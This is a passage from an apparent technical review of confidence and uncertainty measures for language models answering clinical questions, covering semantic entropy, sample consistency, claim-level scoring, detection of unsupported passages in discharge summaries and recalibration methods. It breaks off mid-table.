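Three specialists reviewed the answers to 105 of the questions. With their marks, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose to 0.97 and that of perplexity fell to 0.57. Penny-Dimri and colleagues conclude that the automatic marking had underestimated how well semantic entropy performs. But their detailed results give reason to doubt that the method is nearly perfect.

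| Number of groups | Specialists accepted the lowest-perplexity answer | Specialists accepted the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 90% |
| 2 | 37% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 13% | 0% |
| 5 | 11% | 5% |

When all ten answers form one group, the lowest-perplexity answer is in that group, so the two percentages in the first row should be the same if the grouping is right. The automatic marking gave 86% for both, but the specialists' marks differ by 33 percentage points. Either some groups contained more than one meaning, or the specialists applied a different standard to single answers than to groups. In either case, 0.97 and 0.57 are not directly comparable.

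The percentages also suggest why the AUROC was so high. If each question counts once, they are consistent with the specialists accepting the group in 19 of the 21 questions that had only one, and accepting only three groups among all the other questions. Almost any measure of disagreement would have separated right answers from wrong ones in such a sample. In the full set, about half the questions counted as correctly answered, so the reviewed questions, or the way the specialists marked them, seem to have been unusual.

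The specialists also checked the grouping, which fully succeeded for only 30% of the questions. Success meant that all the answers in a group shared one meaning and that no two groups had the same meaning. A program can often fail this standard even if it makes few errors per pair of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so a program that judged each pair correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 45 right for only about a quarter of the questions. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers from general question sets by hand, their grouping model was right 93% to 96% of the time.

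Even a few errors can change the entropy considerably. If the program put "PE" and "A blood clot in the lung" into groups of their own, the discrete entropy in the worked example would rise from 0.90 to 1.42, although the model's answers were the same. The AUROC of 0.76 shows that the score can still be useful when the grouping is imperfect. It doesn't show that a particular patient's score is reliable. (What counts as the same diagnosis also depends on the clinical decision.)

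### Sample consistency on cases graded by physicians

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) measured confidence by sample consistency because an earlier medical comparison had favoured it. That comparison is more relevant to open-ended diagnosis than most, because the models worded their own answers and physicians graded them.

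The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama2-70B and Llama3-70B. The cases were 418 licensing-exam questions without the answer options, 200 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 105 new questions based on difficult hospital cases. Two physicians graded each answer independently, and a third settled disagreements. The physicians agreed on 93% of the grades.

The researchers calculated the average and minimum token probability of each answer and also asked the models to state their confidence. To measure sample consistency, they ran each question 15 times. They used GPT-4 to count how many answers matched the most common one, and sentence encoders to measure how similar the answers were to each other. The table gives the AUROC of the best consistency score for each model.

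| Model | Diagnosis | Choice of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama2-70B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Consistency did better than both token probabilities and stated confidence in six of the eight comparisons. The exceptions were diagnosis with Llama3-70B, where stated confidence did best, and treatment with Llama2-70B, where token probabilities did best. Token probabilities were generally more informative than stated confidence in the two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B, but less informative in the two newer ones.

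Similarity scores from sentence encoders discriminated best between right and wrong answers, but nearly all of them lay between 0.8 and 1.0, far above the models' accuracy. The share of matching answers, as counted by GPT-4, discriminated slightly less well but was better calibrated, with values much closer to the actual share of right answers.

For diagnosis with GPT-3.5, both the average and the minimum token probability were about as well calibrated as the share of matching answers. This is an exception to the rule that token scores are overconfident in free text, but a narrow one. The researchers tested calibration only for scores with an AUROC of at least 0.7 on diagnosis, and no other model's token scores reached that level.

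Later results are less favourable to comparing several answers. When Ren and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, this method beat token probabilities on medical conversations but not on exam cases. The better method therefore still depends on the model and the kind of case.

### Errors that a model repeats

All these methods treat disagreement as a sign of error, so they can't detect an error that the model makes every time. The breathless patient has an embolism, but if all ten answers were "pneumonia", semantic entropy would be zero and sample consistency would be 1.

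Such errors can often arise in medicine because some diseases are much more common than others. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only unspecific symptoms such as fever. The patient could have flu, a cold or pneumonia, so a good confidence score should be low. But the model has learned to favour common diseases and answers "flu" almost every time. Suppose that half of all such patients do have flu. Always answering "flu", the most likely diagnosis, would be reasonable, but the model would have a consistency of 1 while being right only half the time.

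Abbasian and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for a diagnosis 500 times in the case of the patient with viral pharyngitis, and it gave the same one every time. The entropy was zero, but they point out that entropy alone doesn't show whether a diagnosis is correct.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib answers KRAS G12C (correct) on some runs and KRAS G12D on others. They say that the method doesn't help when a model has learned a misconception or makes systematic reasoning errors.

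Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common repeated errors are. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers and the model's most likely answer all had the same wrong meaning. On trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors may therefore make up a growing share of all errors as models improve.

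The researchers then compared detection methods on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the range of AUROC across the four models and two question sets.

| Score | Errors that vary between runs | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |

Semantic entropy did poorly on self-consistent errors largely because of how those errors were defined. The researchers selected errors on which all the samples agreed, so the entropy had to be at or near zero, and no right answer could score much lower. The definition doesn't determine the token probabilities, so their result is more informative. They were still weak, but they did better than semantic entropy on these errors in seven of the eight comparisons, so they may contain a little information that agreement between answers can't provide.

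A second model may be more useful. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on the internal states of both the model that wrote the answer and a second model that read it. The AUROC on self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93 when the training and test questions came from the same set. The method requires answers marked right or wrong and access to both models' internal states. It is also unknown whether two models trained on similar medical texts would share more misconceptions about medicine than they do about trivia.

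### Cases that punish familiar reasoning

Kim and colleagues wrote 100 multiple-choice questions intended to trigger repeated errors. Each contains familiar clues that point to a standard answer and a detail that rules it out. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which suggests a bleed in the brain, but was born without a brain. About half the questions include the option of seeking more information.

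Five physicians answered 66% of the questions correctly on average. The best models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 got 52% right, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 50%, and OpenAI's o1 got 48%. The researchers ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days to create variation. Judged by the consistency of their answers, all four models were overconfident, including DeepSeek-R1 and o1, which reason before answering. Smaller models were even more overconfident.

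DeepSeek-R1 was what the researchers call "confidently incorrect" on 40% of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, meaning that no more than 4 of its 15 answers to each were right. The label doesn't require the wrong answers to agree, so the model's answers to some of these questions may have visibly disagreed. Because the questions were designed to mislead, the results are weak evidence of how often models repeat errors on ordinary patients. They do show that reasoning doesn't prevent a model from repeatedly reaching the same wrong conclusion.

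A detail unrelated to the diagnosis can also produce a confident error. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto added a sentence about the patient's sexual orientation to exam cases. GPT-5.1 correctly attributed one patient's kidney failure to cirrhosis of the liver. When the case also said that the patient was homosexual, the model attributed the kidney failure to HIV instead, although nothing else in the case supported this, and its semantic-entropy confidence remained high. Across all the open-ended questions, adding the same sentence lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 3.8 percentage points but its average confidence by only 2.3.

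### Results from newer models

The same researchers ran one of the few tests of semantic entropy on open-ended medical questions with newer models. They removed the answer options from the exam questions and used GPT-5-mini to group and mark the answers. To get a confidence score, they divided the entropy by its maximum and subtracted the result from 1. An intensive-care doctor agreed with 89% of the marks in a check.

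The last column below shows the Brier score, $p(1-p)$, that each model would have had if its confidence had always equalled its overall accuracy $p$.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 37% | 71% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% | 88% | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 69% | 90% | 0.24 | 0.21 |

All three models were overconfident, and all three had a worse Brier score than they would have had if every answer were given the same constant confidence. GPT-5.1 did much better on the original multiple-choice questions, where it got 89% right with an average confidence of 93%. Its Brier score there was 0.07, lower than the 0.10 for a constant confidence. Even for this strong recent model, agreement between sampled answers was a much poorer guide to correctness when the model had to word the answer itself.

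Some of the overconfidence may come from the way entropy is converted to confidence. If the maximum is the entropy of ten different answers, a five-to-five split between two diagnoses gives a confidence of 0.70, although each diagnosis has only a 0.50 share of the answers. The Brier score also doesn't show how well confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, and *Calibrated?* reports the AUROC only for the multiple-choice version, where it was 0.80 for GPT-5.1.

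In reasoning models, agreement between answers seems less informative than stated confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 sets of mostly multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average AUROC for 818 health questions. With several samples, the stated confidence is the average over the answers that agree with the majority.

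| Answers sampled | Stated confidence | Share that agree | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.699 | not possible | not possible |
| 2 | 0.719 | 0.634 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.738 | 0.695 | 0.774 |
| 8 | 0.743 | 0.718 | 0.779 |

One stated confidence was about as informative as the agreement between five answers. Averaging the two scores from two answers worked better than using either score alone with eight, which suggests that the scores miss different errors. Agreement may be a weak measure of confidence because a reasoning model considers and rejects alternatives before it answers, so its final answers show less of its uncertainty. In a separate test with one of the models, agreement was indeed less informative after long reasoning than after short reasoning.

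Sampling more answers can make calibration worse. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that combining stated confidence from several answers usually improved calibration on open-ended questions. The exception was CoQA, where some combined scores for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini were less well calibrated than the score from a single answer. These models were right so often that a few differing answers pushed the combined confidence too low. For example, if a model is right 98% of the time and one of its ten answers differs, a confidence of 0.90 understates its reliability.

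### The cost of sampling

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much text as generating one. This may not matter for a short diagnosis, but a reasoning model writes a new chain of thought for every sample. If it writes 5,000 tokens before each answer, ten answers take 50,000. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. A hospital can run the samples at the same time to limit the wait, but it still pays for all of them.

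Grouping ten answers takes at most 45 comparisons, and usually fewer, because each new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each group. Kuhn and colleagues used a grouping model with 1.5 billion parameters, so each comparison took less time than generating a single token with their main model. Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5 for full-sentence answers because its judgements agreed well with people's, but it requires more computation per comparison.

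Where token probabilities are available, obtaining them with the first answer takes almost no extra computation. A system could therefore save computation by sampling more answers only when the first score is doubtful, but it would then accept repeated errors without further checks whenever the model made them with high confidence.

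## Answers that make several clinical claims

Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning works best when each answer makes one claim. Doctors usually need more than the name of a disease, and the rest of an answer can be wrong even if the diagnosis is right. For the breathless patient, a model might write: "She has a pulmonary embolism, brought on by her hip replacement. A CT scan of the lung arteries would confirm it. Give her enoxaparin, 10 mg per kilogram twice a day." Enoxaparin is a blood thinner. The usual dose for an embolism is 1 mg per kilogram twice a day, and ten times that could cause fatal bleeding.

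Suppose that some method gives each claim its own confidence score.

| Claim | Right? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| She has a pulmonary embolism | Yes | 0.95 |
| The hip replacement brought it on | Yes | 0.90 |
| A CT scan would confirm it | Yes | 0.92 |
| The dose is 10 mg per kilogram twice a day | No | 0.35 |
| Average | | 0.78 |
| Minimum | | 0.35 |

The average does not reveal the overdose, because an answer with four claims at 0.78 each would have the same average and no obvious weak point. The minimum distinguishes the two answers, since it is 0.35 for the first and 0.78 for the second.

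Whether 0.78 is a good score depends on what counts as a right answer. A grader who checks only the diagnosis would mark this answer right, one who requires every claim to be right would mark it wrong, and another might give it 0.75, the share of its claims that are right. The average of 0.78 is very close to that share, but it is far too high as an estimate of the chance that a doctor could safely follow the whole answer. If errors in the four claims were independent, that chance would be the product of their scores, 0.28. Testing the calibration of a single score for the answer requires first choosing one of these definitions of a right answer.

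Averaging over tokens hides the error even more, because the overdose may depend on one token, "10" instead of "1". If that token had a probability of 0.35 and the answer's 44 other tokens had 0.97 each, the length-normalised likelihood would be 0.95. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) likewise argues that when a response is checked as one unit, the correct content weakens the signal from an isolated error.

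Like the minimum over tokens, the minimum over claims triggers more false alarms in long answers. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that replacing the average with the minimum lowered the correlation between confidence and factual accuracy by an average of 0.10 to 0.17. But they defined a response's accuracy as its share of correct claims, which favours the average. They add that the minimum may still be better in high-risk uses, where finding any unsupported claim matters more than estimating overall accuracy.

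### Scoring each claim separately

Farquhar and colleagues extended semantic entropy to paragraphs in 2024. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes several questions that the claim could answer. For the dose, one might be "How much enoxaparin should she receive?"
3. The original model answers each question several times.
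4. A program groups the new answers and the original claim by meaning, then calculates the entropy over the groups.
5. The program averages the entropies of all the questions about a claim to get the claim's score.

Suppose the three new answers about the dose are "1 mg per kilogram twice a day", "1 mg/kg every 12 hours" and "1.5 mg per kilogram once a day". Together with the original claim of 10 mg, they form three groups, with two, one and one answers. The entropy is 1.04 nats, out of a maximum of 1.39, so the claim looks doubtful. If the new answers had all repeated the overdose, the entropy would have been zero.

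Asking a specific question keeps the new answers on the same subject. If the model simply regenerated each sentence of a biography, a new sentence at the same point might describe the person's family instead of their profession, which would look like disagreement even if the model had high confidence in both facts.

The researchers tested the method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other detailed coverage. The biographies contained 150 factual claims, and the researchers found 45 to be wrong. They generated six questions for each claim and three new answers to each question, or 2,700 answers in all. When more than half the answers to a question included words such as "unknown" or "unclear", they set that question's entropy to the maximum.

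This score separated right claims from wrong ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also had a higher AUROC than a method that showed GPT-4 the new answers before asking whether the original was true, although that method was slightly better at choosing which claims to keep when a fifth were discarded. The test was small and was not about medicine. Farquhar and colleagues say the main source of errors was the question-writing step, since some questions missed obvious parts of a claim.

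The later comparison by Bouchard and colleagues suggests this is a serious weakness. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 500 biographies each and answered 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, mountains and human nerves. Scoring claims by asking new questions had an average AUROC of about 0.60, even with the best variant for each model and question set. A simpler method, which samples ten complete new responses and checks how strongly each one implies the claim, reached about 0.73.

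Many questions have several right answers, so different answers don't necessarily mean that the claim is wrong. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" could also produce "comedian" or "writer", which are also true. In the enoxaparin example, some patients with clots can take 1.5 mg per kilogram once a day, so part of the entropy came from a valid alternative dose. The simpler method can also mislead, because a true claim gets a low score if the other responses omit it.

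Scoring claims was still much more reliable than taking one token-based score for a whole biography. The table shows how well each score correlated with the share of correct claims. The claim scores come from the simpler method and are averaged over each response.

| Model | Length-normalised likelihood | Average claim score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.03 | 0.69 |
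| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The token probabilities of the whole response were almost uninformative about its accuracy for the two Gemini models and moderately informative for the two OpenAI models.

Token probabilities could also be part of a claim's score. *DECK* (2026) proposes using the probabilities of the words that express the claim, but leaves open how to score a claim that can be worded in different ways. Claim-conditioned probability helps only when the wordings differ by a single token.

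Splitting an answer into claims can also introduce errors. A model might "correct" the dose to 1 mg while copying it, so the program would check a claim the answer never made. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* therefore instructs the model to copy claims word for word. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) chose GPT-4 to split medical answers because Llama 3.3-70B produced wordier and duplicate claims. Duplicates affect an average, since counting a correct diagnosis three times would further hide the wrong dose.

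### Two-phase verification

*Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering* (Wu, Yu and Zhou, 2024) applied a similar idea to medical exam and research questions. The model first answered a question and explained its answer step by step, then wrote a question to check each step. One explanation included the claim that ringed sideroblasts, a type of abnormal red-cell precursor, are characteristic of iron overload. To check it, the model wrote a question about what condition they typically indicate.

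The model answered each checking question twice, first without seeing the explanation and then with the statement in front of it. A smaller model judged whether the two answers implied each other. The second answer makes this comparison easier, because two replies to the same question are more alike in form than a reply and a sentence from an explanation. The uncertainty score is

$$U = \frac{\text{number of inconsistent statements}}{\text{number of statements in the explanation}}$$

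The researchers tested two versions of Llama 2 Chat, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on three question sets. Two-phase verification had an average AUROC of 0.586, compared with 0.533 for semantic entropy and 0.546 for length-normalised entropy. It had the highest AUROC with the larger model, at 0.605, but with the smaller one it scored 0.566, just below length-normalised entropy at 0.576. None of the methods worked well on these models, which are now very old.

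The AUROC measures how well uncertainty about the explanation predicted an error in the final answer, which was "yes", "no" or "maybe" on one question set and a choice from listed options on the other two. It doesn't measure the accuracy of each claim in the explanation. The uncertainty score is also an average, so if one of ten statements is inconsistent, the score is just 0.1, even if that statement gives a lethal dose.

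The method depends on what the model has learned. A model that has wrongly learned that ringed sideroblasts indicate iron overload will probably give that answer both times. Wu and colleagues tried adding passages from Wikipedia and other external sources, but these were often barely relevant to the questions. Newer methods of this type still rely on the model's answers to questions about its own claims, and they can require a lot of computation. *IUQ* (2026), for example, uses about 47% more tokens than an earlier claim-level method.

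### Unsupported words in hospital summaries

A long clinical text may contain only one or two errors, so a useful score should show where they are. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) tested whether language models' internal signals can be used to locate such errors. The study used discharge summaries, which explain a hospital stay to the patient, and the hospital record behind each one. Doctors had written 100 of the summaries and a language model another 100. Two medical experts had marked every passage that the record did not support.

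Unsupported passages made up 7.3% of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.1% of those in the model-written ones. An unsupported passage may still be true, because a doctor may have known about a medicine the patient takes at home that the record doesn't mention.

All the summaries existed before the study, so the tested models read them instead of writing them. At each position, a model calculated its next-token distribution from the record and the preceding words of the summary. Token entropy therefore measured the model's uncertainty about the next word of an existing summary, not its confidence in its own answer.

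The researchers' supervised method, Reverse Probing, runs the model twice, once with the hospital record and once without. It collects up to 454 measurements per token from the smaller models, including token probabilities, entropies and signals from inside the model. A classifier learns from the experts' marks which combinations of measurements indicate an unsupported token. The table gives the results with BioMistral-7B, a model trained on biomedical text, as the reader.

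| Score | AUROC, doctors' summaries | AUPRC, doctors' summaries | AUROC, model-written summaries | AUPRC, model-written summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Token entropy | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Semantic entropy (adapted) | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Reverse Probing | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.23 |

The AUROC here measures how well the method separates unsupported tokens from supported ones. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, accounts for how rare the errors are. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported tokens that the method flags. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and for random guessing it equals the share of all tokens that are unsupported.

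When errors are rare, a method can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. Suppose a method flags 80% of the unsupported tokens and only 10% of the supported ones. In 10,000 tokens of the model-written summaries, it would flag about 164 unsupported tokens and 980 supported ones, so only one warning in seven would be correct. Xiao and colleagues therefore use AUPRC as their main measure.

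Token entropy was close to useless on the doctors' summaries by either measure, probably because unsupported text can still be ordinary. A phrase such as "continue your home medication" is easy to predict in a discharge summary, whether or not the record mentions any medication.

The table makes the comparison look fairer to the other methods than it was. Semantic entropy normally compares new answers to a question, but the summaries had no question to answer again, so Xiao and colleagues asked the model to explain each sentence ten times and measured the entropy over the explanations. A model could explain a false sentence consistently, so the poor result is weak evidence about semantic entropy in its usual form. Reverse Probing also learned from the experts' marks on similar summaries, while token entropy and semantic entropy used no marks.

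Reverse Probing's lead also shrank in larger models. When Llama 3.1-70B processed the model-written summaries, Reverse Probing had an AUPRC of 0.194, compared with 0.183 for the best of the eight adapted methods. The test sets were small. A test set containing a fifth of the 100 model-written summaries would have only about 23 unsupported passages.

The most useful single measurement was how much the model's raw next-token scores changed when the researchers removed the hospital record. The average probability of the neighbouring tokens came second. Token probabilities can therefore help find errors in clinical text when a trained classifier combines them with other signals, even if the entropy at each token is uninformative by itself.

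### When a broad list of diagnoses is the right answer

Doctors often want a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain the symptoms. Each entry is a kind of claim, but the entries don't have to agree. For a breathless patient who hasn't had any tests, a good list might include pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and heart attack. Spreading probability over all three could be a sign that the model knows medicine well.

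Researchers call uncertainty from the case itself *aleatoric* and uncertainty from gaps in the model's knowledge *epistemic*. A confidence score calculated from the spread of answers, such as entropy, mixes the two. Suppose two models both give embolism 0.5, pneumonia 0.3 and a heart attack 0.2, so both have an entropy of 1.03 nats. The user then adds that a CT scan shows a clot in a lung artery. The first model raises embolism to 0.98, while the second leaves its probabilities unchanged. The first model's uncertainty came from missing information about the case, but the second seems to lack the knowledge needed to interpret the scan.

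This idea has an exact form. If $D$ is the diagnosis, $x$ the case and $F$ a finding that the user has not supplied, then

$$H(D \mid x) = \underbrace{I(D; F \mid x)}_{\text{doubt the finding would remove}} + \underbrace{\sum_f P(f \mid x)\,H(D \mid x, f)}_{\text{doubt that would remain}}$$

The equation assumes that the model's probabilities before and after the finding are consistent with each other, which isn't guaranteed. The remaining uncertainty also isn't due only to a lack of knowledge, because another test might still be needed.

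*Why Don't You Know?* tested how different sources of uncertainty affect confidence scores. Its researchers wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one that asked for any one of several right answers, and one that left out a detail needed to answer. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio averaged over five models, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
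|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods in the study did worse on questions with several good answers and on ambiguous questions, but for opposite reasons. If $N$ answers are equally good and the model gives each a probability of $1/N$, the negative log-probability of any one of them is $\log N$. With three good answers that is 1.10 nats, so the model looks uncertain even if it knows all three. On ambiguous questions, the models looked too certain because they almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and often answered it consistently.

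These were general-knowledge questions such as "Name an animal that lives in the desert", where any desert animal is a correct answer. In a differential diagnosis, entries can be reasonable without being true, since a patient with an embolism may have none of the other diseases on the list. A test that marks each entry right or wrong will therefore count a sensible list as mostly errors.

Doctors also seem to want different help when a case is ambiguous than when the model lacks knowledge. A survey in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) presented clinicians with one case of each kind. For the ambiguous case, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the model to abstain. For the knowledge gap, 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9% wanted the model to abstain. A system can't determine which of these to offer from a single entropy score.

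Some researchers therefore measure ambiguity separately. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) prompts a model to rate the clarity of a medical question from 0 to 1. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines an ambiguity signal with uncertainty scores and reports an AUROC of up to 0.904 on trivia questions, but leaves fully automatic ambiguity labels to future work. The number of diagnoses in an answer is not a substitute for an ambiguity signal. In one evaluation prompt, *Green Shielding* (2026) instructs the grader to look for an explicit statement that the diagnosis is uncertain, and not to count a broad range of diagnoses alone.

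### Entropy over pooled lists

*Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* describes a system that applies entropy directly to lists of diagnoses. After one program interviews the patient, Llama 3.1-70B produces five lists independently. The system pools all the diagnosis labels and groups those with the same meaning. If $p_j$ is the share of labels in group $j$ and there are $C$ groups, its uncertainty score is

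$$H = \frac{p_1 \log_2 (1/p_1) + \dots + p_C \log_2 (1/p_C)}{\log_2 C}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, and cases that score above 0.5 get closer review. Under the paper's interpretation, 0 means the samples agree completely and higher values mean they disagree more. That would be correct if each sample named one disease, but it is wrong when samples list several.

| The five samples | Labels in each group | $H$ |
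|---|---|---|
| All name only embolism | 5 | 0 |
| Four name only embolism, one names only pneumonia | 4, 1 | 0.72 |
| All list embolism, pneumonia and heart attack | 5, 5, 5 | 1 |
| Each names a different disease | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

(With only one group, the formula divides zero by zero, so the system has to define the result as 0.) Five identical lists of three diseases get the maximum uncertainty score, the same as five samples that have nothing in common and higher than some samples that disagree about the diagnosis.

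In the main test of 150 simulated patients, the average score was 0.928. Since no score can exceed 1, at least 129 cases must have been above the threshold of 0.5, and the system would have sent at least 86% of the patients for closer review. It counted 74 cases as correct and 76 as wrong, so at least 53 of the cases it counted as correct were above the threshold.

The paper reports that $H$ was slightly lower when the interview covered more of the standard symptom questions, with a correlation of −0.18. This correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in $H$ and could arise if fuller histories led to shorter lists. The paper doesn't test whether $H$ predicts errors.

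The paper's accuracy measure makes high entropy even harder to interpret. The paper counted a case as correct if the right disease appeared anywhere in the pooled lists. Listing more diseases improves the chance of a match and will often raise $H$ as well, so high entropy could go with *higher* measured accuracy. The same rule may explain much of the system's reported improvement from 38.0% to 49.3%, because the basic version had only one list to match against. Requiring a more complete interview while keeping a single list lowered accuracy to 32.7%.

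A score for lists could instead treat each disease's inclusion as a separate claim and count how many samples include that disease. If all five lists named pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and heart attack, each would score five out of five, while a disease named in only one list would score one out of five. Comparing the first entries would also show whether the samples agree on the most likely disease. But if the patient had a pulmonary embolism and all five lists left it out, there would be no claim about it to score, and the samples could still agree perfectly.

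## What recalibration and referral thresholds can repair

A score that is far too high can still be useful if the error is consistent, because recalibration can correct it without changing the model. A hospital could have doctors mark a few hundred past answers right or wrong, then calculate how often answers with a given score were right. If answers scoring about 0.95 were right 60% of the time, the software could display 0.60 for the next answer with that score.

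### Fitting a correction to past answers

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the marked answers. It turns a score $c$ into a probability,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ac + d)}}$$

where the fit chooses $a$ and $d$ to make the doctors' marks as probable as possible. With $a = 20$ and $d = -18.5$, scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 become 0.79, 0.62 and 0.38. With a negative $a$, the method can even turn perplexity into a probability.

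Recalibration can't change the order of the answers or the AUROC as long as the recalibration curve rises strictly with confidence. The wrong answer "Takotsubo cardiomyopathy" had a higher arithmetic mean token probability (0.82) than the right answer "Pulmonary embolism" (0.75). Platt scaling would lower both numbers but still rank the wrong answer higher, no matter how many past answers the doctors marked.

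Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting function that never falls as the score rises, without assuming any particular curve. Where the share of right answers dips, it gives the neighbouring scores the same value. The table shows this for four invented groups of 100 answers each.

| Original score | Share right | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 40% | 0.45 |
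| 0.98 | 70% | 0.70 |

Isotonic regression never ranks a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one, but it can merge different scores into ties, which can change the AUROC. Here the AUROC rises from 0.638 to 0.650, but on new answers it could move slightly in either direction.

Temperature scaling is a partial exception. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, describes it as a standard correction that divides the raw token scores by a constant $T$ before the softmax. It preserves the ranking of the candidate tokens at one position, but it can change the ranking of answers to different questions. Suppose each diagnosis is one token. For one patient, the model gives 0.52 to its first choice and 0.12 to each of four others. For a second patient, it gives 0.50 to each of two diagnoses. With $T = 2$, the first patient's 0.52 falls to 0.34 while the second patient's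 0.50 doesn't change. The order reverses because the correction depends on the whole distribution, not just the top probability.

### Corrections that use more than the score

Adding other information to the formula can change the order deliberately. To include the number of tokens $L$, Platt scaling needs one more term:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ac + bL + d)}}$$

With $a = 20$, $b = -0.05$ and $d = -17.5$, a 40-token answer with a score of 0.95 gets a probability of 0.38, and a five-token answer with a score of 0.92 gets 0.66. The negative $b$ lowers the probability of long answers, even when their average is high. Software can count tokens automatically, but the marked answers have to include right and wrong ones at all the usual lengths, or the estimate of $b$ will be unreliable.

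Correcting for question type takes more work, because someone has to label the type of every past and future question, and each type needs enough marked answers of its own. The correction can also help less than the overall AUROC suggests. Suppose a model gives every answer a score of 0.95 and is right on 80 of 100 questions about definitions and 30 of 100 about procedures. The AUROC is 0.50. A correction by type changes the scores to 0.80 and 0.30, and the AUROC over all 200 answers rises to 0.75, but within each type it is still 0.50. A surgeon who asks only about procedures would be no better at spotting wrong answers than before, so the AUROC is worth checking within types as well as overall.

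Token probabilities can be one input among several. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* calculates their geometric mean separately for the diagnosis and the reasoning, then combines these means with other signals, such as hedging words. The paper warns that the geometric mean may reflect fluency and doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and it doesn't treat the mean as a sufficient measure of confidence.

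### Recalibration on questions about medical images

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested recalibration on eight open models that answer questions about images, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. The questions came from three collections of medical images, mostly radiology, and included both closed questions, such as yes-or-no, and open-ended ones. Confidence was measured either by how much 20 sampled answers agreed in meaning or by asking the model to state it.

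All eight models were overconfident, more so on open-ended questions. Qwen3-VL-32B was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 95%. Larger models weren't consistently better calibrated, and neither were models that reasoned before answering.

Byun and colleagues fitted each recalibration method on part of the data and tested it on the rest. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error of stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.042, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.035. The AUROC stayed the same with Platt scaling and changed by at most 0.011 with isotonic regression.

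To change the order, the researchers added a second signal to the Platt formula. They sampled ten answers with the original image and ten with a slightly altered one, then calculated a score that tends to be high when an answer depends little on the image. The table gives the results on open-ended questions, with calibration measured by adaptive calibration error.

| Model | Source of confidence | Calibration error, raw | After Platt scaling | AUROC, raw or Platt | AUROC with the image signal |
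|---|---|---|---|---|---|
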